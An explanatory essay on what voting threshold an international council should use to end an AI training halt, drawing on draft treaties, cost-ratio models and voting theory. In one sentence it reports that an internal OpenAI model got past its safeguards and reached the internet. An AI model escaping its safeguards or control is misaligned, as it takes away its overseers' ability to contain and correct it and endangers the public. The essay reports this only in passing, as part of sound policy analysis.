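# Choosing the voting threshold for ending an international AI halt

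## The decision to end an AI halt, and the rules proposed for it

An AI halt is an international agreement that bans training AI systems above a set amount of computation. No such agreement is in force, but researchers have drafted some, and most of their proposals treat the halt as temporary, so the participating states would eventually have to decide whether to resume training. A bare majority may end the halt while the danger remains, but if the decision must be unanimous, a single government can prolong the halt long after the reason for it has passed. Most of the drafts set the voting threshold in a sentence or two.

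### What a halt would restrict

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest published proposal. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and is meant to keep anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until people know how to do it safely. Its main instrument is a compute cap, which limits the size of training runs. Training sets a model's internal parameters, and its size is the number of arithmetic steps it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The agreement would ban any run above 10^24 FLOP. Further training of existing models would have a lower limit of 10^23, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Anyone could train below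 10^22 without approval, and people could keep using today's AI systems.

Leading developers had already exceeded this cap when MIRI proposed it. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and according to MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement, about thirty models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as of 2025. A halt of this kind would therefore roll back large-scale training somewhat as well as freeze it.

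Scher and colleagues propose limiting the computation used in training, which inspectors can check. They would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can predict a system's capabilities with confidence before it is trained. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. NVIDIA designs most of them, and TSMC fabricates them on machines that only ASML makes. Sixteen of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24, so an operation small enough to escape notice would struggle to get near the cap.

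Computation is an imperfect stand-in for capability, because better training methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for five years under an unchanged cap, a run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that would have taken 243 times as much computation at the start. The agreement therefore restricts research into training methods. Where that restriction fails, the cap allows more capable models each year, even if nobody votes to change it.

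One reason to end a halt eventually is that broad restrictions give up the benefits of further development. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that most proposals envision an end for this reason, though some authors would permanently rule out certain levels of capability. The MIRI agreement has no end date. It says the halt might have to last decades and suggests conditions for lifting it: a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in aligning AI with human intentions, an established consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to continue development.

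Lifting is a collective decision to raise the compute cap or end the halt. Finke envisions gradual increases in the cap and notes that a large enough one would amount to terminating the agreement. States might also vote on lifting because they fear the halt is failing, rather than because it has succeeded. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders weighing the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence despite the agreement against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves.

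### Where politics stands in December 2026

So far only companies have paused AI work, and no group of states has agreed to a halt. In July, Finke described efforts towards such a halt as still in very early stages. That month, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing AI development. By September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). President Trump was sceptical. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models that month, after an internal model got past its safeguards and reached the internet.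 On 30 November, Amodei said in an essay that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks; he also wants the US government to have the power to halt development of advanced systems temporarily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published an essay arguing for limits on how far a superintelligence may surpass people. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), those limits would rise in tiers as companies prove their safeguards, but the essay does not explain the role of government.

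### Four rules and two mistakes

A voting threshold is the number of votes, q, that a proposal needs out of n voters to pass. Under simple majority, it needs more than half. A supermajority is any threshold above simple majority and below unanimity, and the most common is two-thirds. Unanimity requires every voter to vote in favour. Under consensus, the chair puts the proposal to the participants without a vote, and it passes if none of them formally objects.

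Each threshold also determines the size of the blocking minority, the smallest group whose opposition defeats a proposal. When everybody votes, that group has n − q + 1 members. For a council of fifteen, the numbers are as follows.

| Rule | Needed to pass | Enough to block |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 8 votes | 8 voters |
| Two-thirds | 10 votes | 6 voters |
| Consensus | no formal objection | 1 objector |
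| Unanimity | 15 votes | 1 voter |

In the three rows with a vote, the two figures add up to sixteen, so raising the threshold by one vote shrinks the blocking minority by one member. Simple majority is the only one of the three that requires as many members to block a proposal as to pass it. Consensus and unanimity look alike in the right-hand column, but a government that has doubts and doesn't want to be seen to obstruct can let a proposal pass under consensus by keeping quiet, whereas under unanimity its missing vote defeats the proposal.

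The council can go wrong in two ways. It can lift the halt while further training is still dangerous, which is premature resumption. Or it can keep the halt, possibly for good, after lifting has become safe, which is lock-in. Suppose nine of the fifteen members vote to raise the cap. Under simple majority the cap goes up, and under a two-thirds rule it stays where it is. If the nine have misjudged the danger, the higher threshold has prevented a premature resumption. If they have judged correctly, it has prolonged a halt that no longer protects anyone. For any given set of votes, a higher threshold lowers the chance of the first mistake and raises the chance of the second. (States may of course vote differently once they know what the threshold is.)

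People could push for either mistake. Finke expects companies with a financial stake in frontier AI to put substantial effort into meeting the agreement's condition for relaxation, whether or not they satisfy its intent. He allows that others might spend resources on keeping the agreement in place after AI development has become safe.

### What the drafts provide

Under the MIRI agreement, the United States and China make up the initial Executive Council, which decides by consensus, so nothing changes if the two disagree. Amendments also require the Council's consensus. Other parties may recommend them, but the Council need not adopt the recommendations. An increase in the FLOP limits could also start with the agreement's technical body, which may adjust the limits subject to a veto by either Council member. The article on revision provides for this veto, while under the commentary on that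 article, any relaxation of the limits requires the Council's consensus. The two rules have the same effect if both governments are attentive, since either can block an increase alone.

Scher and colleagues argue that a small council keeps the agreement flexible, because few parties have to approve a change, and that consensus protects it from short-term pressure to relax the limits. With two members, the choice of rule hardly matters, because a simple majority, a two-thirds majority and consensus all require both votes. Consensus becomes stricter than the other two only when a third member joins, and Scher and colleagues anticipate that other powerful states may get seats. If the Council grew to fifteen and kept its consensus rule, the number of members able to veto lifting the halt would rise from two to fifteen.

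The second draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The draft shares the MIRI agreement's cap of 10^24 FLOP, its article numbering and long stretches of its wording, but its voting rules differ. Article III creates an Executive Council of fifteen, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for states that the full conference of parties elects. Each member has one vote and none has a veto. On matters of substance, the council seeks consensus for 24 hours. If it doesn't reach one, a majority of the members present and voting decides.

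The simple majority rule appears to cover raising the cap. Article IV, which sets the cap, allows the treaty's Technical Secretariat to modify it through the process in Article III, which begins with a proposal from the secretariat's head, the Director-General, and ends with the council's vote. Article XIV requires a majority vote from the council for changes to specific definitions and implementation methods, including those relevant to Article IV. These provisions don't distinguish lowering the cap from raising it, or a small rise from a large one.

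A proposal to raise the cap can pass with the votes of fewer than half of the council's fifteen members. The quorum is two-thirds of the members, or ten, and if all ten vote, six votes are a majority. If "present and voting" excludes members who abstain, as it usually does, four votes would be enough with four abstentions, and one vote would be enough with nine. Article XIV's looser wording, a majority vote from the Executive Council, could mean eight of the fifteen, but Article III is more specific. These low figures are worst cases, since members who opposed a rise would have a strong reason to attend. Still, the rule permits a rise in the cap against the votes of both the United States and China. A proposal that fails narrowly can also come back to a different council, because half of the elected seats change hands or come up for re-election each year.

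The If Anyone Builds It draft uses all four rules, and its other provisions are stricter. The council can make exceptions for particular uses, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, and allow supervised training runs above the cap for them, but only with a two-thirds majority and if the Director-General deems the activity safe. Oddly, a single exception for medical AI therefore needs more support than a higher cap for everybody. Amending the treaty is harder still. One third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and all parties must then accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, however, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days.

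Ending the halt outright would probably require an amendment. Article I bans the development of superintelligence by any means, and it is not among the articles whose details the council can change by majority. Article XIV also reserves "fundamental revisions" to the purposes of the later articles for the amendment process, but it does not define when a higher cap becomes a fundamental revision. A council majority could leave the ban in Article I untouched and raise the cap to 10^27, a thousand times the original figure, and a state that objected would have to argue that this defeated the purpose of Article IV. Finke's observation about large increases applies with some force here, because this draft requires only six votes for a council decision but the assent of every party for an amendment.

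Both drafts would remain in force indefinitely, so the halt continues if a proposal to lift it fails. Both also let the Director-General make an immediate thirty-day change to the cap in an emergency.

Many more people have endorsed a prohibition than have worked on how to end one. Tens of thousands signed the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which, as Scher and colleagues quote it, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. "Consensus" here means agreement among scientists, not a procedure for states. The statement does not set a voting rule or name a body to certify that either condition is met, and governments could disagree about whether they are.

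Finke finds that the mechanism for weakening or ending an agreement has received little attention because early work concentrated on the restrictions themselves. He surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and none specifies criteria that would void the whole treaty. They mainly cover withdrawal by a single state. If a halt agreement had no provision for ending it, Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would still let the parties terminate it at any time if all of them consented. Finke recommends that a new organisation propose the conditions for relaxing the cap during a first term of five years. All the parties would have to accept these conditions, which he thinks would keep them from being too lax or too strict. If unanimous acceptance seems too unlikely, he would let a designated subset of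 the signatories decide, but he does not specify its size.

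## What each mistake would cost

The cost ratio, R, is the loss from premature resumption divided by the loss from one more voting period of needless halt. If a needless year of halt causes a loss of one unit and a premature resumption causes a loss of fifty, R is 50 for a council that votes once a year. The higher R is, the more votes the council should require before it lifts the halt.

The denominator covers a single period because a council that wrongly refuses to raise the cap can vote again. A mistaken refusal that the council corrects a year later loses a year of benefits, and lock-in is a long run of such refusals. R therefore depends on how often the council votes. If it votes monthly instead of annually, each wrong refusal loses about a twelfth as much, so R is about twelve times as high, though the danger is the same. R is also too high for a council that tends to repeat its refusals.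 Most governments that vote no this year will still be in office next year, with the same reasons. If a justified proposal has a one-in-five chance of passing at each annual vote, the first refusal delays it by five years on average and so loses about five times the benefits counted in the denominator.

The numerator of R depends on how often a dangerous lifting ends in disaster. If it leads to extinction one time in ten, the expected loss is a tenth of the loss from extinction, and R falls by the same factor. R includes this probability but not the probability that lifting is safe (the prior, r), and most statements about AI risk combine the two. Finke calls the probability of human extinction under unrestricted development substantial, and Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. A council voting after fifteen years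 of safety research would face different odds from either. Finke imagines asking a panel of experts a more useful question, which is how likely extinction is over the next 25 years or so with the agreement in place and how likely it is without it. He expects governments to dispute the answers, since some will worry more about unemployment and others about AI systems that escape control.

### Lives

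Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the most detailed case that delay is harmful. About 62 million people die every year, and Bostrom thinks a safe superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths. In his simplest model, the average person lives another 40 years without superintelligence. With it, life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years because medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence has probability x of killing everyone at once, and the only alternative is never to launch it, then launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

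The 97% compares launching now with never launching, so it does not show that almost any halt should be lifted. It also measures the harm of lock-in, since a permanent halt takes 1,360 of their 1,400 years from people now alive and is, by this count, 97% as bad as extinction. A one-year halt does far less harm. Bostrom does not calculate R, but his figures are enough to do so. A person with 40 years to live has roughly a one-in-forty chance of dying in any year, so a needless year of halt takes about 34 years of expected life. Extinction takes about 1,366 years if the council could have lifted the halt safely a year later, which makes R about 41. R falls to 33 if a safe launch was ten years away, and to little more than 1 if launching would never have become safe, because extinction then takes only the 40 years that people would have had anyway.

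These figures probably overstate the cost of a short delay. If one person in forty died each year, there would be around 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the actual number. With the actual number, R is above 100.

Bostrom also considers how long to wait if the danger falls over time as safety research advances. He finds that it is usually best to launch at once if the initial risk is low. At higher risks, some delay is better, typically a single-digit number of years. The best wait is longest when safety improves fairly slowly, because fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and negligible progress makes it pointless (unless the risk is so extreme that it is best never to launch). He expects the quickest progress just after developers have a system capable of general intelligence but before they deploy it, because they can then run tests on the system itself. A halt at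 10^24 FLOP would stop development well before that point. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects safety to take longer. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that getting the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that nobody is just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence.

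No one should rely heavily on the exact delays. In the preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers, and the working paper leaves out future generations.

### Growth

A halt would also hold back living standards. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk would be worth taking for faster growth. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of ending humanity. Jones says he made up the risk figures. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, six times annual consumption per person. In the model, using the AI is worth the risk until that multiple reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the risk.

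How long it is worth running the AI depends on how quickly people lose interest in extra consumption as they get richer, which economists describe with a parameter, γ. At γ = 1, a given percentage rise in consumption always adds the same amount of wellbeing. Jones finds that it is then worth running the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, extra consumption can raise wellbeing up to a limit, and it is worth running the AI for only four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, the best choice in both cases is to stop immediately.

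His second model is closer to a vote on lifting the halt. Society decides once whether to adopt the AI, and all the danger comes at the moment of adoption. If things go well, growth rises from 2% to 10% a year. At γ = 2, adopting the AI is worthwhile only if the chance of extinction is below 4.9%. Even a technology that delivered infinite consumption overnight would justify a risk of no more than about 7%, because of the ceiling on wellbeing. If AI raises growth to 10% and also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the acceptable risk rises to 29%, because longer lives, unlike extra consumption, don't lose their value as people get richer.

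Like Bostrom's 97%, Jones's break-even risks measure how bad a permanent halt would be relative to extinction. His equations can also be used to calculate the loss from waiting one year, though he does not do so. The values of R in the table below are based on the assumptions that lifting the halt when it is dangerous to do so always causes extinction, and that the council could have lifted it safely if it had waited a year.

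| Assumptions | Loss from a permanent halt, as a share of the loss from extinction | R with annual votes |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, years of life only | 97% | about 40 |
| Jones, γ close to 1 | 35% | about 140 |
| Jones, γ = 2 | 4.9% | about 520 |
| Jones, γ = 3 | 1.9% | about 910 |
| Jones, γ = 2, death rate halved | 29% | about 150 |

The two models differ enormously on how bad a permanent halt would be, but much less on a single needless year. Even on Bostrom's assumptions, which most favour haste, a premature resumption is as bad as forty needless years of halt. If only one premature resumption in ten led to extinction, R would range from about 4 to about 90, so resuming too early would still be worse than a needless year in every row. But R is of little use for judging a rule that would let one stubborn government refuse to end the halt for generations. The middle column matters more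 there, and its values range from negligible to almost as bad as extinction.

Neither calculation includes what a pause might achieve. Jones notes that it may be best to wait while safety research reduces the danger. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended the model to include pauses that make AI safer. In August 2025 he reported that his code had contained an error and that, with the error corrected, pauses are worthwhile for some parameter values.

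### When the halt itself is dangerous

The usual argument for caution is that extinction is permanent and delay is not. Scher and colleagues make the first point when they call AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity a worse danger than catastrophes people could survive. The second point assumes that a halt only postpones benefits. A halt may also cause harm, in which case a needless year of it is worse than the table shows.

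Suppose each year of halt brings a 1% chance that a covert project causes the catastrophe the halt is meant to prevent. Suppose also that safely lifting the halt would remove that chance, perhaps because open and well-inspected developers would build advanced AI first. One more year of halt then carries an expected loss of at least 1% of the loss from extinction, so R cannot exceed 100, however much weight a voter gives to the future. At 5% a year, R cannot exceed 20. Nobody has measured this risk, but it may affect R more than anything in Jones's model.

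Opinions differ on how easily a government could cheat. Anthropic warned in June that AI training is far easier to hide than a missile silo, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). The statistician William Fithian is less worried. He told Nautilus, for *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (2026), that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips and four to six months, which would be very hard to disguise as something else. Both could be right, since only small runs are easy to hide. The worry is that a cheat will come to need a smaller run or will acquire more chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between the United States and China and finds that a secret project would take less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, because computing power keeps accumulating while both sides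 comply. Finke considers another risk, a state that never signed and acquires enough chips for a run at the cap. It could then build a data centre quickly, as the fastest construction of a frontier one so far took about four months.

Even if nobody cheats, the threefold yearly improvement in training methods that Scher and colleagues cite would weaken the cap. A cap on training also doesn't limit the computation used to run models. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can reach frontier-level performance if their users use enough computation to run them, for example by sampling many answers or letting them reason at length.

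Erosion weakens the case for keeping an old halt without making it safe to end. A halt that no longer restrains capabilities provides little protection to justify its drawbacks. But Bostrom warns that if chips and methods improve throughout a pause, developers could use all the improvements at once when it ends, and the sudden jump might be more dangerous than steady progress would have been. In that case both the numerator and the denominator of R grow, and it is hard to say which grows faster.

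More than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere think a "hardwired pause" could slow much of this erosion. Their working paper, published in early October 2026, proposes that states stop making chips capable of training frontier models, switch factories to chips that can only run existing, approved models, and gradually retire the older chips. Three of the researchers, Fithian, the economist Barry Eichengreen and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, write in Mint that such a pause could continue for "a decade or more", depending on how fast training efficiency improves. In the Nautilus interview, Holliday says "maybe 10 years", assuming that the United States and China both want to pause and each can verify the other's compliance. The three estimate only how long a pause could hold and leave the question of whether to have one to policymakers.

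If they are right, a hardwired pause would raise R. People would keep the economic benefits of today's AI, so a needless year of the halt would do less economic harm, and cheats would have fewer chips to work with. The pause would also make the halt slower to undo. Once states had retired their training chips, they could resume large-scale training after a vote only as fast as factories produced new ones. That lag would give the council time to reconsider a bad decision, but it would add years to a halt that was no longer needed.

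A long halt may create groups that benefit from prolonging it. The three authors concede that the developers of approved models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stop them. Bostrom fears that enforcement would require a strong control apparatus and push the world toward totalitarianism. One more year of either might do little damage, but after twenty years the monopolists and the inspectors could have considerable influence over how governments vote. The denominator of R would not include this effect because it counts one year at a time.

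### Whose losses count

Bostrom's numbers leave out everyone not yet born. Extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, whereas a year's delay would make each of them wait at most a year for AI's benefits. Counting them should therefore raise R, as it does in Jones's model, where lowering the discount rate raises R at γ = 2 from about 520 to about 1,700 if AI brings only growth.

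If AI also halves the death rate, R rises only from about 150 to about 200, but the loss from a permanent halt rises from about 30% of the loss from extinction to 91%. This result, which Jones found surprising, occurs because he holds the birth rate constant. Fewer deaths then make the population grow faster for ever, and a permanent halt would prevent most of those future lives. If the number of births each year is fixed instead and lifespans double, he puts the figure at 50%. Someone who cares about the distant future therefore has reason to tolerate a few mistaken refusals but to be very afraid of an endless series of them.

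People who care mainly about themselves may prefer to launch AGI sooner. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* suggests that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. Bostrom adds that the old, the sick and the poor gain most from an early launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

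Governments differ in similar ways. In Jones's model at γ = 2, a country with half the United States' consumption per person would have an R of about 250, half the American figure, because its people gain more wellbeing from the same rate of growth. If a country as rich as the United States expected lifting the halt to raise its growth to only 4%, because most of the profits went elsewhere, its R would be about 1,000. These two governments could agree on every fact about the danger and still differ fourfold over how many needless years of the halt would be as bad as a premature resumption.

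Rivalry widens the gap. In the essay Lifland replies to, Dario Amodei of Anthropic rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A government that thinks this way about a competitor may see lifting the halt as a loss, even when lifting it is perfectly safe, if the competitor would gain more. In that case, the government loses nothing from a needless halt, and no evidence of safety would give it a reason to vote to end one.

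## The cost of being outvoted and the cost of reaching agreement

When some governments expect to gain from lifting a halt and others expect to lose, a low voting threshold lets those that would gain impose the decision on the rest. A high threshold protects the governments that would lose, but winning the extra votes takes time, and a few governments can withhold their votes until they get concessions.

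In the sixth chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock imagine a person choosing a voting rule for a long series of decisions without knowing which side they will be on in each. This person faces two kinds of cost. The first, external costs, are the losses they expect when other people decide against their interests. These costs are highest when any single member can order action on behalf of the group. They fall as the required number of votes rises, and they reach zero under unanimity, because each person can then block anything that would hurt them.

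Decision costs are the time and effort it takes to reach agreement. They rise with the number of votes required, steeply near unanimity. If a proposal needs eight votes out of fifteen and one member asks too much, its sponsors can turn to someone else. If it needs all fifteen, every vote is essential, so each member stands to gain by holding out. Buchanan and Tullock also count the bargains that people fail to strike. For a halt, these would probably be the largest decision cost, since the world would go without the benefits of further development while the council bargained over lifting a halt that was safe to lift.

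### An example with fifteen states

The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs. Buchanan and Tullock draw the cost curves without numbers, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose losing a vote costs a state 150 units and no state can predict which side it will be on. If q of the 15 states vote for a proposal, each state has a (15 − q)/15 chance of being outvoted, so its expected external cost is 10 × (15 − q). Let the decision cost be 10 × q/(16 − q), where q is the number of votes needed and 16 − q is the size of the smallest blocking minority.

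| Votes needed | External cost | Decision cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| 10 | 50 | 17 | 67 |
| 11 | 40 | 22 | 62 |
| 12 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 13 | 20 | 43 | 63 |
| 14 | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| 15 | 0 | 150 | 150 |

Twelve votes is the best threshold here. It drops to ten if the cost of losing a vote is halved and rises to thirteen if that cost is doubled. Unanimity is best only if losing a vote costs more than 1,200 units, eight times the original figure.

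Nothing in this calculation makes eight votes special. Buchanan and Tullock thought simple majority was just one of many possible rules, and would be special only if one of the cost curves had a sharp kink at the midpoint. They expected people to want something close to unanimity for decisions that could do them severe damage, such as taking their property. Lifting a halt while training is still dangerous would certainly do severe damage. But a long halt could also cause large losses, which should be counted among the costs that rise with the threshold.

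The threshold also affects who would join. Buchanan and Tullock argue that people will let a group decide a matter only if the voting threshold is neither so low that they fear what others will do to them nor so high that they expect the burden of bargaining to outweigh what they could gain. A government with frontier AI developers might refuse to sign a halt that any one member could prolong, while a government without such developers might see little point in a halt that eight others could end.

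Buchanan and Tullock's model works less well when people can predict which side they will be on. They concede that it has little relevance to a society divided into lasting coalitions, one of which has a clear advantage when the rules are written. Governments negotiating a halt would know whether they had frontier developers, so each would have a good idea of which threshold suited it. They would know less about their position twenty years later, so the model is a better guide to a halt that lasts for decades than to the first vote on ending one.

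### When the losers lose more than the winners gain

Even if reaching agreement took no time or effort, a higher threshold would not always be better for the group as a whole. Suppose each state that benefits from a proposal gains one unit and each state that suffers loses one. If nine states gain and six lose, the proposal does more good than harm, but a two-thirds rule, which requires ten votes, would block it. A threshold of seven would be too low, because seven states could pass a proposal that harmed the other eight. The political scientist Douglas Rae concluded that simple majority is best when gains and losses are symmetric in this way, and Taylor proved it in *Critique and comment* (1969). Straffin (1977), in *Majority rule and general decision rules*, showed that simple majority also makes a group's decisions as responsive as possible, on average, to its members' preferences, and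 that no other rule does as well if the group has an odd number of members.

In *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (2010), the economists Patrick Schmitz and Thomas Tröger let some voters care more than others but assume that neither option has an advantage in advance. Simple majority is still best if voters' preferences are independent or tend to move together. It can fail when people in the minority usually care more than people in the majority.

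Supporters and opponents of ending a halt seem to have unequal stakes. *Garbled Elections* (2006), an earlier paper by the same economists, gives a formula for the best threshold in such cases. Let b be the average loss of a proposal's opponents divided by the average gain of its supporters. If k of n voters are in favour and each gains one unit, the proposal does at least as much good as harm when k is at least b × (n − k). The best threshold is a share b/(1 + b) of the votes. On a council of fifteen, that is eight votes when b is 1, ten when b is 2 and twelve when b is 4. Unanimity is the best threshold only if b is above 14.

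The formula doesn't include the number of states likely to oppose lifting the halt. A proposal likely to hurt many states doesn't need a higher threshold for that reason, because those states will vote against it anyway. The threshold only has to correct for what votes don't record, which is how much each voter gains or loses. The correction is imperfect because it uses averages. A state that hardly cares has the same vote as one that cares a great deal, and in the worst case, with a very large electorate, Schmitz and Tröger find that even the best threshold is scarcely better than a coin toss.

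People also seem to choose thresholds that are too moderate. In *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority*, Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues (2017) asked 130 people, in groups of five, to choose voting rules for a project before they learned whether they would gain or lose from it. In one illustration, each person has a two-thirds chance of gaining €2 and a one-third chance of losing €5. The best threshold is 5 × 5/(5 + 2), or about 3.6, which means four votes. Participants chose higher thresholds when the possible losses were larger, but fewer than half of their choices were optimal. A rule that let one person decide the outcome was best in a third of the tasks, yet 73% of participants never proposed one. If everyone had voted selfishly under the chosen rules, more than a third of the possible gains would have been lost on average. Diplomats with staff and months to prepare might do better,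 though they would also have more reason to settle on a familiar fraction.

### States that share the danger but not the profit

States without frontier developers would share the harm if lifting the halt caused a catastrophe, but they might see little of the profit if it went well. Suppose the danger is as bad for each state as a loss of three units, and each supporter of lifting expects a profit of four. Each supporter then gains one unit on balance and each opponent loses three, so b is 3 and the best threshold is twelve votes. Any four states could then block the proposal. They would be right to do so, since eleven supporters would gain eleven units in total and four opponents would lose twelve.

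But this argument depends on the profit being small. If each supporter expected a profit of nine units instead of four, its net gain would be six, b would be a half, and the best threshold would be only five votes. Five governments could then expose ten others to a risk they did not want to take. Schmitz and Tröger's formula allows this because it adds up gains and losses across all voters, regardless of who receives them. Concentrated profits therefore don't justify a high threshold by themselves, and can even justify a low one.

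Buchanan and Tullock avoid weighing one person's gain against another's loss. In their next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, they point out that a proposal that benefits only some people can still win everyone's consent if the winners compensate the losers. Their example is a factory whose smoke damages the surrounding houses. If the damage is greater than the cost of cleaner equipment, the householders can pay for all of the equipment and still be better off, and the factory's owners lose nothing by agreeing. If six supporters each gain six units and nine opponents each lose three, the supporters could pay the opponents 27 units and still have nine left. They would have to do this under unanimity, but could keep all 36 units if the threshold were six votes or fewer.

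A higher threshold would also make it harder for developers' governments to buy the votes of a small coalition. Suppose lifting the halt brings a total profit of 30 units, which governments can share as they like, and the danger still does three units of harm to each of the fifteen states. The total harm is then 45 units, which exceeds the profit. Under simple majority, two states with developers could still pass the proposal by offering six others slightly more than three units each, because the eight states together lose only 24. With a threshold of ten, the profit would only just cover the coalition's losses, and with eleven it would fall short. Some harmful proposals could still pass at eleven if the profit were larger. Only unanimity would stop them all, but it would also let any member demand most of the profit from a good proposal.

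Governments could share some of the profit from advanced AI through cheap access to models, chips or a cut of the revenue. Danger is harder to compensate for. A state might accept payment for a small increase in the risk of catastrophe, but the payment would be worthless if the catastrophe happened. Its citizens might also disagree with their government about how much payment is enough.

### Waiting for a better proposal

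*On the Optimal Majority Rule* (Compte and Jehiel, 2010) finds that the best threshold depends largely on whether members can share out the gains. In the paper's main model, members cannot do this. A committee considers a new proposal in each period and can only accept it or wait for another. Each member's payoff has one part that is the same for everybody and another that varies from member to member and averages zero. A member votes for a proposal if it offers more than they expect to get by waiting, and the search ends when enough members vote in favour.

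In their numerical example, the common part can be anywhere from −1 to 3, and the individual part anywhere from −1 to 1. If the committee is very large and its members are patient, a member's expected payoff is as follows.

| Share of votes needed | Expected payoff | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-third | 2.67 | Mediocre proposals pass |
| One-half | 3 | Almost nothing |
| Two-thirds | 2.67 | Some delay |
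| Unanimity | 2 | Long delay |

A large committee will always have someone for whom the individual part is close to −1. Under unanimity, even an excellent proposal has to satisfy that person. The committee eventually passes an excellent proposal, but by then the delay has reduced its value by a third. With a threshold of one-third, there is little delay, and members vote for mediocre proposals because they fear that others will soon pass something worse.

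The best threshold in this model is the share of members who can expect to do better than average from a proposal. That share is half if outcomes are spread symmetrically around the average. It is above half if most members do slightly better than average and a few do much worse. It is below half if a few developers' governments take most of the gains, for much the same reason that large profits lowered the threshold in Schmitz and Tröger's formula.

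Compte and Jehiel get the opposite result when members can divide the gains however they like. The total gain varies from period to period, and a proposal passes only if the total is large enough to satisfy the required number of members. A higher threshold then makes the committee wait for larger gains, and unanimity is the best rule. A decision to lift a halt probably falls between the two models, because governments can share revenue but can't choose how dangerous the technology is.

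The case against unanimity also depends on the size of the committee. If members are patient enough for a committee of that size, unanimity is best even when they can't divide the gains. A council of fifteen might or might not meet that condition. The amendment procedure in the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, which lets a single party block a change to the treaty, is closer to the large committee in which unanimity does badly.

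If a council kept voting until it reached a decision, members could also use delay to show how much they cared. In *Repeated Voting with Complete Information*, Kwiek (2012) studies a committee that votes repeatedly until one of two options gets the required majority, with each extra round leaving members worse off. Requiring a supermajority moves power from the voter in the middle to voters with stronger views. Kwiek finds that simple majority is not the most efficient rule in this setting, because it ignores the strength of opinions. But a government might hold out either because its people face a serious danger or because it profits from the halt, and its vote would not show which.

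### The bias towards keeping the halt

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, in a choice between two options, simple majority is the only rule that satisfies a few fairness conditions. As Goodin and List explain in *Special Majorities Rationalized* (2003), the rule must give a result for every pattern of votes, count all voters equally and hold both options to the same standard. If voters switch to an option, the result must never move against it, and a single switch must be enough to break a tie.

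A two-thirds rule for lifting a halt breaks the condition about equal standards, because on a council of fifteen, lifting the halt needs ten votes and keeping it needs only six. Goodin and List quote the political theorist Brian Barry's complaint about such rules: "It would be impossible to get the requisite majority for the status quo, either!" They also prove that no rule can at once hold both options to the same standard, let a minority block a decision and avoid a tie whenever one side has more votes. A rule could keep the standards equal by requiring a special majority for either option and otherwise calling the result a tie. That wouldn't help a halt council much, because states would still need to know whether the cap applies during the tie.

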